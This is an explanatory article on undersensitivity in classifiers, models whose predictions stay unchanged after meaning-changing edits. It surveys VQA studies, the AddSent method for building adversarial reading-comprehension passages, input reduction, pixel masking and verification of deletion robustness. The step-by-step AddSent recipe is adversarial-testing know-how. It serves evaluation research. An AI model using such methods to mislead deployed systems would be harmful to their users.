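# Classifier undersensitivity: when altered inputs still receive the same prediction, and how it was first documented

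## What it means for a prediction to be too stable

Undersensitivity is a failure in which a machine-learning model's prediction stays the same even though the input has changed in a way that changes the correct answer. Suppose a program sorts helpdesk messages by the action they call for, and it files "You need to install Ubuntu" under "install". If it also files "You need to uninstall Ubuntu" under "install", it is undersensitive to the change of verb. The opposite failure is oversensitivity, in which the prediction changes although the correct answer has not, as when a typo in the first message makes the program misfile it.

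### Classifiers, labels and scores

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It might sort photographs into "cat", "dog" and so on, or helpdesk messages into "install", "remove" and "update". Engineers train the program on examples that each carry a label, the class someone recorded as correct, and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. Large language models, which write free text, also work as classifiers when a task allows only a few answers. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five such models decide, yes or no, whether a patient needed to see a clinician in person.

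The true label of an input is the answer a competent human judge would give. Papers in this area call this judge the "oracle". Recorded labels usually match the true label but are sometimes wrong, and a newly edited input has no recorded label.

A typical neural-network classifier computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j, where z_k is the logit of class k. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 for "install", "remove" and "update" give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the prediction is "install". If an edit to the input lowers the first logit from 3 to 2, the probability of "install" falls to about 0.67, but the prediction is still "install".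 A prediction can therefore stay the same when the logits and probabilities change, though some work on image classifiers sets the stricter condition that the logits stay the same as well.

Much of the research on undersensitivity concerns reading comprehension, where a system receives a passage and a question and selects part of the passage as its answer. There are too many possible answers to treat each as a named class, and two answers that differ by a word can both be right. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a large set of questions about Wikipedia articles that *SQuAD* (2016) introduced, therefore comes with two measures, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of answers that match a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words by combining precision (the share of the system's words that appear in the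 reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the system's answer) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough", precision is 1, recall is 2/4, and F1 is about 0.67, while exact match is 0. Each question gets its highest F1 across the reference answers, and the final F1 score is the average over questions.

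People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 when one person's answers served as the predictions and other people's as the references. Most mismatches came from optional words like "movement of the", and few from real disagreement. Comparing two answers word by word can therefore count a prediction as changed when its meaning is the same, which matters when measuring undersensitivity.

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) defines an "adversarial example" broadly, as an input deliberately built to confuse a model. Most research uses the term more narrowly, for inputs that expose oversensitivity, such as a photograph with faint noise added that looks the same to a person but gets a different prediction. Adversarial examples can also exploit undersensitivity. To build one, an attacker alters an input so that its true label changes but the model's prediction stays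 the same.

### The four cases

An edit may or may not change the true label, and it may or may not change the prediction. The table shows the four combinations for the helpdesk program, starting from "You need to install Ubuntu" with the correct prediction "install". *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) uses the change from "install" to "uninstall" as one of its examples.

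| Edited message | Prediction stays "install" | Prediction becomes "remove" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You have to install Ubuntu" (true label still "install") | Correct | Oversensitivity |
| "You need to uninstall Ubuntu" (true label now "remove") | Undersensitivity | Correct |

The upper row contains a meaning-preserving edit and the lower row a meaning-changing one, where "meaning" is shorthand for the true label. Here f is the model, o is the judge, x is the original input and x′ is the edited one. The model is undersensitive to the edit when f(x′) = f(x) but o(x′) ≠ o(x), and oversensitive when f(x′) ≠ f(x) but o(x′) = o(x).

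These conditions have a small gap. Suppose the program had wrongly filed the original message under "remove". Leaving "uninstall Ubuntu" under "remove" would then satisfy the condition for undersensitivity, even though the answer is right by luck. Chen and colleagues close the gap by requiring that the model got the original right, f(x) = o(x), so the unchanged prediction must be wrong. The definition in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) does not include that requirement.

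They also point out that the same mistake can count as undersensitivity or oversensitivity, depending on which input it is compared with. Suppose a program wrongly files "You need to uninstall Ubuntu" under "install". Compared with "You need to install Ubuntu", the mistake is undersensitivity. But if the program correctly files "You need to remove Ubuntu" under "remove", the mistake is oversensitivity compared with that sentence, because a harmless change of wording has changed the prediction. Both terms describe how a model responds to a particular edit, so they can't be applied to a single wrong answer without a second input to compare it with.

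Researchers have given the lower-left cell, or something close to it, a string of names:

- "Stubborn" was the word that Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, chose for systems that give the same answer to a question whatever picture comes with it, though they offered the adjective only as a teaching aid.
- "Overstability" comes from Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, who meant a failure to tell a sentence that answers a question from one that merely shares words with it.
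- "Insensitivity", in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (2018), is the tendency to predict the original label for an altered input that closely resembles the original.
- "Excessive invariance" is Jacobsen and colleagues' term for image classifiers whose output stays fixed while the content that determines the class changes.
- "Undersensitivity" is the term of Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, for a prediction that survives a meaningful change to the text when it should not.
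- "Obstinacy" is what Chen and colleagues call the same thing, with "fickleness" as its opposite.

### When a stable prediction is right

Engineers usually want stable predictions. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side consists of about 150,000 numbers, and a classifier has to reduce them to one of perhaps a thousand classes, so each class must contain an enormous number of different photographs. A cat is still a cat when it moves to the left of the frame, sits in dim light or is half hidden by a chair. Jacobsen and colleagues call changes like these "nuisance" perturbations because the judge's answer stays the same, and they call a change "semantic" when the judge's answer changes. Invariance to nuisance changes is a large part of what a classifier has to learn, but it becomes an error when it extends to semantic changes.

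Whether a change is a nuisance change or a semantic one depends on the task. Dyeing a cat's fur is a nuisance change if the classes are "cat" and "dog", but a semantic change if the task is to identify the cat's colour. Even an edit that reverses the sense of a sentence can leave the correct label unchanged. Chen and colleagues give an example from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Someone who hears "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" can infer that the speaker wants some outdoor activity. The inference still holds if "great" is changed to "bad", because it depends on the second half of the sentence.

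A prediction that never changes can be right every time. In the picture questions that Agrawal and colleagues examined, people had asked "What covers the ground?" only about pictures with snow on the ground. A system that always answers "snow" to this question makes no mistakes, so its answers don't show whether it used the picture.

Recent language models also have trouble telling when an edit should change their answer. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave 50 programming problems to six leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One set of edits reversed a key word, for example turning "max" into "min", so that the correct program would be different. They ran each resulting program on the original problem's tests, counting a pass as solving the old problem again and a failure as adapting to the edit. Only 54% of the programs failed.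 The share that really adapted is probably lower, since the models also failed about 8 to 15% of the unedited problems. But a language model chose the words to reverse, and some reversals may have left the old program correct.

### Three kinds of edited input

The meaning of an unchanged prediction depends on what remains after the edit. In the simplest case, shown in the table, the edited input has a new correct answer that the model can give. "Remove" is one of the helpdesk program's classes, so any other prediction for "uninstall Ubuntu" is a mistake.

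Other edits produce a well-formed question that the passage doesn't answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added more than 50,000 such questions to the Stanford dataset. According to one passage, the extinction of the dinosaurs let the tropical rainforest spread, but the question is whose extinction led to the rainforest's decline. "The dinosaurs" is a tempting but wrong answer. A system should decline to answer, and it scores 1 for declining and 0 for anything else on both exact match and F1.

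Expecting a system to withhold its answer to an altered question only makes sense if it has a way to decline. The original dataset guaranteed an answer to every question, so systems trained on it alone were never trained to say there was none. Welbl and colleagues tried altered questions on such a model and found the results hard to interpret for this reason. Niu and Bansal require less of dialogue systems. The system may be unable to act on an edited request, but its reply should at least differ from the old one, even if it is only "Sorry, I cannot help with that."

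Language models have become better at declining to answer, but unevenly. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) covers four smaller models from 2024 and 2025. They mostly declined correctly when a question lacked necessary information (scores of 0.92 to 0.95) but did badly when a question's premise was impossible.

Automatic word swaps produce nonsense questions like "Who built the monks?", and deleting words soon leaves fragments. A competent judge could not answer these, except perhaps by saying that the question is broken, and Welbl and colleagues consider it unclear what anyone should expect of a model on such text. If the prediction stays the same, the model did not need the missing words to produce it, but this is weaker evidence than a wrong answer to a sensible question. Ismailov and Asanova interpret such a result inconsistently.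 After they deleted most of the words of a problem but left the name of the function to be written, the models still solved the original about 85% of the time. Their abstract treats this as a fault, but a later passage calls it "genuine robustness".

### The two facts a test must establish

To show undersensitivity, a test has to establish that the true label changed and that the prediction did not. The prediction is usually easy to check by running the model on both inputs and comparing the results. Chatbots complicate this because their answers to the same input can vary from run to run. Gourabathina and colleagues put each case to each model three times and took the majority answer.

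The true label is harder to determine, because running the model doesn't reveal it. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the preservation of meaning as a property of the edit, not the model. The same applies to a change of meaning, so someone has to judge the edited input. Research on oversensitivity in images could largely skip this step, because noise too faint to see doesn't change what an image shows. In text, a small edit may or may not change the meaning. Jia and Liang observe that most edits to a sentence do change its meaning, which makes harmless edits hard to produce automatically. A test of undersensitivity still has to check each edit, because the correct answer must have changed in every case it counts.

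Welbl and colleagues checked by hand 100 altered questions of each of two types. The model had given all of them the same answer as the original questions. When a program had swapped ordinary words for others of the same part of speech, only 51% of the questions were valid, meaning that they were well formed and called for a different answer or for none. Another 15% still had the same correct answer, so the model was right to repeat it, and the rest were ungrammatical or incoherent. When the program had swapped names of people, places and the like, 84% were valid. People also make mistakes when they try to write unanswerable questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 questions that people had written for this purpose and found that 7% had an answer.

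Asking a panel of experts is a more careful way to check whether an edit changes the right answer. Gourabathina and colleagues tested for oversensitivity by editing a patient's gender or tone in ways meant to preserve the right medical recommendation. In case some edits did change it, they had three physicians judge each version of a case and repeated the analysis on only the cases where the majority verdict stayed the same. On these cases, the physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 percentage points on average, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. They add that an unchanged yes-or-no verdict does not prove that two descriptions are medically equivalent.

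A test of undersensitivity would reverse this filter and keep the cases where the majority verdict changes. But no physician in the study saw two versions of the same case, so a verdict may have changed because of the different doctors rather than the edit. The test would then count a model as undersensitive even though it was right to keep its answer.

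## First reports in question answering, 2016 and 2017

In visual question answering, a system receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "How many zebras?", and produces a short answer. Much of the research in 2016 used the VQA dataset, which has about 204,000 photographs with three questions each and ten people's answers to every question. The systems were classifiers that typically chose among the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training data. Agrawal and colleagues changed each part of the input, the photograph and the question, while keeping the other the same.

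The study examined three models. The basic model turns the photograph and the question into separate lists of numbers, combines them, and computes a score for each answer. Its accuracy on the validation questions, which were held back from training, was 54%. The other two use attention, giving more weight to the parts of the picture relevant to the question. They reached 57% and 60%, and the more accurate one had won that year's VQA Challenge, a public competition. Accuracy is the dataset's own measure, which gives partial credit when the ten people who answered a question disagreed.

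### The same answer for different pictures

Some questions appear in the dataset many times, word for word, with different photographs. Agrawal and colleagues took the 263 questions that came with at least 25 images each, ran the models on all of those images, and measured how often each model repeated an answer to the same question. The plain model gave the same answer for at least half the images on 56% of the questions, compared with 42% and 40% for the attention models. On yes-or-no questions, however, the weaker attention model repeated answers more than the plain model did.

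None of these percentages is an error rate. If half the photographs paired with "How many zebras?" show two zebras, a perfect system will answer "2" for half of them. Working out how much of the 56% is undersensitivity would require the same count for human answers, which the paper does not give. It does report that, on questions where one answer covered between 50% and 55% of the images, accuracy was 56% for the plain model and 60% and 73% for the attention models, in each case higher than the model's overall accuracy.

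Another check in the same paper gives better evidence of the picture's role. The plain model and one attention model first answered with the question and an average of many images in place of the photograph, then with the photograph alone. Adding the missing question changed the answers about 40% more than adding the missing photograph did.

### Half a question

In their test on questions, Agrawal and colleagues kept the picture the same and fed in the question a few words at a time. For one photograph of a man on grass, the plain model answered "umbrellas" to "What", "shadow" to "What type" and "kite" to "What type of". It answered "grass" to "What type of surface", and adding the remaining words ("is the man standing on?") did not change the answer.

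When given only half the question, the plain model gave the same answer as it did to the full question in 40% of cases, and the attention models did so in 49% and 45%. The plain model kept 68% of its accuracy on full questions, and the attention models kept 74% and 67%.

"Grass" was the right answer in the example, and a person could probably have given it after four words too, so reaching an answer early is not always a fault. Half a question also often has no correct answer. As with other fragments, an unchanged prediction is then only weak evidence of undersensitivity.

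### Why repeating an answer pays

Agrawal and colleagues end by remarking that this behaviour is in some sense correct, given the models and the data, because training is meant to capture the statistics of the dataset. Training makes the recorded answers as probable as possible by minimising the sum of −log P(answer | image, question) over the training examples.

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "2" is the correct answer to 39% of the questions in the VQA dataset that begin "How many". A model that can't count, and can use only the fact that a question begins with these words, minimizes its loss by giving "2" a probability of 0.39 and every other answer a probability equal to its own frequency. Since "2" then has the highest probability, the model predicts "2" for every such question, whatever the picture shows. It can't do better than this without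 counting, and the same prediction also works on the test questions, which have the same bias.

Some of the bias arose because people wrote the questions while looking at the photograph, as with the question about snow-covered ground. Goyal and colleagues found that answering "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a", without looking at the picture or reading the rest of the question, gives an accuracy of 87%.

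### Pairs of similar pictures with different answers

If a model can score well on a dataset by repeating the same answer, one remedy is to pair each question with two similar pictures that have different answers. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues had already done this for yes-or-no questions about clipart scenes in *Yin and Yang* (2015). They showed workers a scene and a question and asked them to change the scene as little as possible so that the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky.

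The pairs test undersensitivity directly, because the correct answer differs between the two scenes by design. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model answered both scenes correctly. A model with no access to the scene must give both the same answer, so it scores 0. After training on the original data, a model that used a description of the whole scene got 3.2% of the pairs right, and a model that concentrated on the objects named in the question got 9.8%. After training on a similar number of balanced examples, the two models scored 23.1% and 34.7%.

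Guessing at random on each scene would get 25% of the pairs right. A model can score as low as 3.2% only if it gives both scenes the same answer most of the time or, implausibly, gets many pairs exactly backwards. This is stronger evidence of undersensitivity than the following year's repetition counts, although it concerns clipart and only two possible answers. To check the true labels, Zhang and colleagues had ten people answer the question for each edited test scene. For about 15% of the balanced test set, the most common answer differed from the one the editor had intended, and the pair test excludes those cases.

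Workers can't easily redraw a photograph, so Goyal and colleagues had them look for another one. For each question in the VQA dataset, a worker saw the 24 photographs most similar to the original, as measured by the internal values of an image classifier. The worker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For example, "What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if the picture has a woman in it. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new picture, and their most common answer was recorded.

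The resulting dataset, VQA v2.0, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, nearly twice as many as the first version. It is not fully balanced. For 22% of the questions, workers reported that none of the 24 photographs was suitable, often because the question called for something rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the new picture had the same answer as the old one.

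Models trained on the original data did worse on the balanced questions. The challenge winner's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. Retraining the model on the same amount of balanced data raised its accuracy to 56.1%, and using all the balanced data raised it to 59.1%, so more of the recovery came from the extra data than from the balancing.

Goyal and colleagues also counted identical predictions within pairs, using the weaker of the two attention models that Agrawal and colleagues had examined:

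| Training data | Same prediction for both pictures | Both predictions correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 59.9% of pairs | 13.5% of pairs |
| Balanced | 49.4% of pairs | 17.7% of pairs |

In about 40% of pairs, the retrained model gave the same answer for both pictures when the correct answers differed, even assuming that it gave identical predictions for every pair whose pictures shared an answer. In some of these pairs, its one answer was wrong for both pictures, and the stricter definition of undersensitivity excludes those cases. Balanced training raised the share of pairs with different predictions by 10.5 percentage points, but the share with two correct predictions by only 4.2 points.

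Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* that even after balancing, the training and test questions of VQA v2.0 had similar distributions of answers, so a bias learned in training could still improve test accuracy. They divided the questions again so that no combination of question type and answer, such as "What color is the" with "white", occurred in both sets. The challenge winner's accuracy dropped from 59.7% to 36.3%, and a model without access to the picture dropped from 43.0% to 16.0%.

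This test is harsh because, for any type of yes-or-no question that occurs in both sets, all the training questions have one answer and all the test questions have the other. A model can therefore fit those training questions perfectly without using the picture. The drop in accuracy confirms that the models rely on answer frequencies in the training data, but unlike the pair tests, it doesn't measure how often a prediction stayed the same when the picture changed.

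### AddSent and the term "overstability"

In 2017, Jia and Liang used the Stanford dataset to look for overstability in reading comprehension systems. A system that picks answers by matching words would have trouble distinguishing "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" from "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", although the two sentences state different facts.

To exploit this weakness, they wrote a program called AddSent, which adds a misleading sentence to the end of the passage. It works in four steps:

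1. The program alters the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the correct one, from a list that has one fake answer for each of 26 types. Here the fake answer is "Central Park".
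3. It combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 handwritten rules. The outcome is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement's grammar. Three others then throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the correct answer to the original question.

AddSent tries each surviving version on the system under test and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant called AddOneSent picks a surviving version at random, so it needs no access to the system.

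Jia and Liang used both programs to test sixteen published systems on 1,000 questions. They had used only four of the systems while developing the method. As a control, they gave the same kind of material to three crowdworkers per question and took the majority answer. The table shows F1 scores, with the systems' scores averaged.

| | Original passages | AddSent | AddOneSent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
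| Sixteen systems | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

Much of the 13-point fall for people under AddSent comes from the way the program selects sentences. It tries up to five and keeps the one that gives the worst result, and over five attempts a person is likely to make a mistake for unrelated reasons. AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison, and under it people lost 3.4 points while the systems lost 28.8.

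The added sentences very rarely changed the correct answer by accident. Jia and Liang read 100 of one system's failures and found only one where the added sentence could be read as answering the original question. In that case, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which hardly alters the meaning.

### What AddSent measures

That check establishes that the correct answer stayed the same, but the prediction changed. In the four-way table of edits and predictions, this is oversensitivity, and Welbl and colleagues list the added sentences among edits that preserve meaning. The program does make a meaning-changing edit when it replaces ABC with NBC, but only as a step in building the extra sentence, so the system under test never has to answer the altered question. Jia and Liang's explanation for the changed prediction is a form of undersensitivity. Because the system picks an answer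 from the wrong statement, they infer that it can't tell a statement about NBC's foreign distribution from one about ABC's domestic distribution.

A direct test would be to ask about NBC's foreign distribution without changing the passage, and check whether the system still gave the answer about ABC. In their closing discussion, Jia and Liang suggest testing systems for tasks such as machine translation in a similar way, by making edits that change the meaning and looking for those that leave the output unchanged.

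Several findings support their inference. The wrong answer came from the added sentence in 96.6% of the four main systems' failures, but in only 27.3% of human errors. The attack also failed more often on short questions. Among the questions where it failed against one system, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those where it succeeded. This fits the inference, because after one word of a short question is changed, the added sentence shares few words with the question.

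Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) provided further support a year later in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*. They estimated how much each word of a question contributed to a newer system's answer by moving gradually from an empty question to the full one and adding up each word's effect on the probability of the answer. They then sorted 1,000 AddSent examples by whether the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that the system relied on heavily. The attack failed in 63% of the examples where such a word was missing and in 40% of the rest. A system that matches a few words of the question and neglects the others would behave this way. In one example, the system gave little weight to "Super" in a question about a Super Bowl, and a sentence about a "Champ Bowl" fooled it.

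Other results fit this explanation less well. Jia and Liang also tested the four main systems by adding strings of ten common English words, chosen by a program that tried many combinations and kept those that lowered F1 most. The strings were gibberish and made no deliberate use of words from the question, yet average F1 fell from 75.7 to 46.1. The systems can't have been mistaking a near-miss for an answer, since the passage contained none. They were oversensitive to added text in general, and some of the damage from AddSent may have the same cause. When the program could also use words from the question, F1 fell to 6.7, so shared words do seem to matter a good deal.

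To try to remove this weakness, Jia and Liang retrained one system on passages with added sentences, and its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used a new set of fake answers. On these passages the retrained system scored 39.2, hardly better than the original's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the stock fake answers, such as "Jeff Dean" for any person. A system can therefore do much better on AddSent without getting better at telling apart names such as ABC and NBC. This complicates later work that uses AddSent to test defences against undersensitivity, including that of Welbl and colleagues.

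## Predictions that survive deleted and shuffled words, from 2018

Agrawal and colleagues had shortened questions by keeping only the first words. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) instead used the model's own scores to choose which words to delete. They were examining a common way of explaining predictions, which highlights the words that matter most to a model. If the highlighted words are the important ones, deleting the others should leave a fragment that makes sense of the prediction, but most of the fragments were gibberish.

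### Input reduction

Their procedure, input reduction, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full input and note its prediction and the probability it gives that prediction.
2. Score each word by how much the probability falls when the word is removed. A word whose removal lowers it from 0.90 to 0.60 scores 0.30, and a word whose removal raises it gets a negative score.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score.
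4. Repeat on the shortened input for as long as the prediction stays the same.

Scoring every word this way takes one run of the model per word. Feng and colleagues instead estimated all the scores at once from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the numbers representing each word change. To find shorter fragments, they added beam search, which keeps several partly reduced versions of the input and tries deleting each of the five lowest-scoring words.

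They shortened questions from the Stanford dataset and the VQA dataset, leaving the passage or picture intact. Their third task was natural language inference, using the SNLI dataset, where the model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). For this task, they shortened only the hypothesis.

In one passage from the Stanford dataset, the Panthers used San Jose State's practice facility before the Super Bowl, while the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The model computes separate probabilities for where the answer starts and ends, and its answer was "Stanford University" at every step of the reduction.

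| Question | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

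"Broncos" was removed first because it had the lowest score, even though nobody can tell which team the question is about without it. Confidence barely changed until the last step, when it dropped to 0.40 and 0.50. In another example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", and the model still gave the same correct answer, with its confidence rising from 0.78 to 0.91.

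With beam search, the fragments averaged 2.27 words for the Stanford questions, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA. Input reduction keeps only fragments that preserve the prediction, so the findings are how short the fragments get and how confident the model remains. The SNLI figure is the least surprising, since SNLI has only three labels and a search through many fragments will often find one that keeps the original label by chance. A chance match is less likely for the Stanford questions, where the model has to pick the same few words out of a whole paragraph.

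Feng and colleagues tested whether the fragments still made sense to people by giving crowdworkers 200 examples per task that the models had answered correctly. One group saw the full inputs and another saw the reduced ones. F1 on the Stanford questions fell from 80.58 with full inputs to 31.72 with reduced ones, and accuracy on VQA fell from 76.11% to 40.60%. On SNLI, accuracy fell from 76.40% to 27.66% for entailments, but only from 55.40% to 52.66% for neutral pairs.

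One SNLI fragment comes closer to undersensitivity than the others. The premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis, "Two man is dancing on the street", contradicts it. When the hypothesis was reduced to "dancing", the model still predicted "contradiction", with a confidence of 0.71. A person who treated that single word as a claim would surely say that it follows from the premise.

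### Overconfidence or undersensitivity?

Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence. The model is trained to give high probability to the recorded answer for every input, so it never learns to assign low confidence. They considered whether training too long was the cause, but models saved earlier in training behaved similarly.

They therefore trained the models further to maximise entropy on reduced inputs as well as the log-probability of the recorded answers on normal ones. Entropy, −Σ p log p summed over the possible answers, is largest when all the answers are equally probable.

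| | Stanford questions | SNLI | VQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words left, before | 2.27 | 1.50 | 2.30 |
| Words left, after | 4.97 | 2.20 | 2.87 |
| Accuracy on full inputs, before | 77.41 | 85.71 | 61.61 |
| Accuracy on full inputs, after | 78.03 | 85.72 | 61.54 |

The question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. People's F1 score on the reduced Stanford questions rose to 51.61. Further training on randomly shortened inputs did not lengthen the fragments, so the choice of deleted words mattered. Even so, two words were usually enough to keep a prediction the same on SNLI.

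The paper's conclusion also mentions "oversensitivity", which refers to the word importance scores. In one reduction, "advertisement" went from the most important word at the second step to the least important at the third, after the deletion of a single minor word, even though the prediction stayed the same. Later researchers concentrated on the stable predictions. Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, cite the same experiments as evidence of "under-sensitivity".

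Patterns in the data may also have contributed. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI hypotheses to a model with a different design, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Two models would agree this often if certain words in SNLI hypotheses tend to appear with certain labels and both models had learned to use those words as shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data without determining it.

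### Images with 95% of the pixels masked

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, did much the same with photographs. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes such as "bird" and "ship", and repeatedly masked the pixel that mattered least to a network's confidence until only 5% were left, about 50 pixels per picture. One network trained on whole pictures classified 95.2% of whole test pictures correctly and 94.8% of the masked ones, and on average was slightly more confident about the masked ones. When a random 5% of pixels were kept instead, its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. Four people shown only the selected 5% averaged 19.2% accuracy.

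They call it "overinterpretation" when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, a widely used network needed only about 9% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence. For a picture of a pizza, these pixels were mostly on the plate and the table.

Carter and colleagues argue that the leftover pixels carry real statistical patterns of the dataset and do not merely expose overconfidence. A new network trained only on the selected 5% of each CIFAR-10 picture classified 95.0% of test pictures with the same masking correctly, compared with 51.3% for one trained on random pixels. But the procedure picks pixels that preserve the first network's prediction, so the pattern of masking may itself reveal the answer. A second network of the same design, trained on whole pictures, classified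 only 25.8% of the first network's masked pictures correctly. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that each network relies on different patterns, but one would also expect this result if the selection encoded the first network's prediction.

Two remedies made the networks need more pixels. One averaged the outputs of several networks, and the other masked a random 20% of pixels in both training and testing. Masking lowered one network's accuracy from 95.2% to 94.2%, but on pictures with noise, blur and other corruptions it raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.4%. A network trained to resist faint adversarial noise still overinterpreted.

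### Proving that deletion cannot raise confidence

Beam search can find a fragment that makes a model more confident, but it can't show that no such fragment exists. A sentence of 20 words has more than a million possible reductions. In a study separate from the reading-comprehension paper by the same lead author, Welbl, Huang and colleagues tried to cover all of them with a proof. They required that deleting words never raise the probability of the original prediction. If ŷ is the prediction for input x, the requirement is that P(ŷ | x′) ≤ P(ŷ | x) for every x′ that results from deleting words from x.

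Their method, interval bound propagation, works through the model layer by layer, computing a lower and an upper limit for each internal value across all possible deletions. For example, if one value lies between 1 and 3 and another between 2 and 5, their difference lies between −4 and 1. The final result is an upper limit on the probability of ŷ. If this limit is no higher than the original probability, no deletion can break the rule. The calculated range may be wider than the true one, because two values may not reach their extremes under the same deletion. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the rule is broken.

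They applied the method to deletions from SNLI premises, using a fairly small model that compares each premise word with each hypothesis word. The last two columns of the table count only inputs that the model also classified correctly.

| Training | Accuracy | Rule proved | No violation found by beam search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 77.22% | 2.83% | 3.36% |
| Entropy, as in Feng and colleagues | 77.32% | 5.82% | 6.28% |
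| Adversarial, with beam search | 76.09% | 5.48% | 23.76% |
| Interval bounds | 75.51% | 18.36% | 19.26% |

Beam search found an actual violation for about 96% of the correct predictions made by the model with standard training, so loose limits do not explain that model's low figure. Training with the interval bounds, which penalised the model whenever the upper limit was too high, increased the number of proofs the most. On MNLI, a more varied dataset of the same kind, this training raised the share of proofs from 7.77% to 17.44%, but accuracy fell from 60.00% to 44.95%.

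Adversarial training, which here meant training on the worst deletions that beam search could find, may have worked better than the proofs could show. For inputs of up to 12 words, Welbl, Huang and colleagues could check every deletion. The adversarially trained model was correct and obeyed the rule on 31.90% of these inputs, although the interval method could prove this for only 5.13%. The model trained with interval bounds was correct and obeyed the rule on 20.68%.

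Welbl, Huang and colleagues describe their rule as conservative because it forbids confidence to rise but does not require it to fall. They allow for rare exceptions, such as deleting "somewhat". Neutral pairs look like a bigger exception. If the premise is "A man in a suit is walking" and the hypothesis is "The man is going to work", the suit is weak evidence for the hypothesis, so deleting "in a suit" ought to make "neutral" more certain. Some violations are therefore reasonable, and the share of inputs that break the rule overstates the fault.

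### Shuffled words

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words of one sentence per example in six yes-or-no tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. The classifiers were versions of BERT and two similar models, which learn from large amounts of general text before training on a particular task. They used only examples that a classifier had answered correctly before shuffling, split evenly between the two answers. On five tasks, 76% to 89% of predictions stayed the same after shuffling. On the sixth, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, 51% did. A good classifier should keep about half its predictions on that task, because shuffled sentences are ungrammatical and half the originals already had that label.

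Some of the surviving predictions on the other tasks were also reasonable. One task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, and "not duplicate" is a sensible answer for a scrambled question. Of all predictions on this task, 83% survived. Even if every "not duplicate" prediction survived, at least 66% of the "duplicate" predictions must have too.

The classifiers did not need word order because they mostly relied on individual words. For at least 60% of the film-review sentences, a single word such as "thrilling" was enough to predict the label. In the task of deciding whether a passage answers a question, Pham and colleagues found that 15 of 144 components matched similar words in the question and the passage regardless of position. Switching these off cut accuracy from 100% to 76%, whereas switching off 15 random ones left it at 97%.

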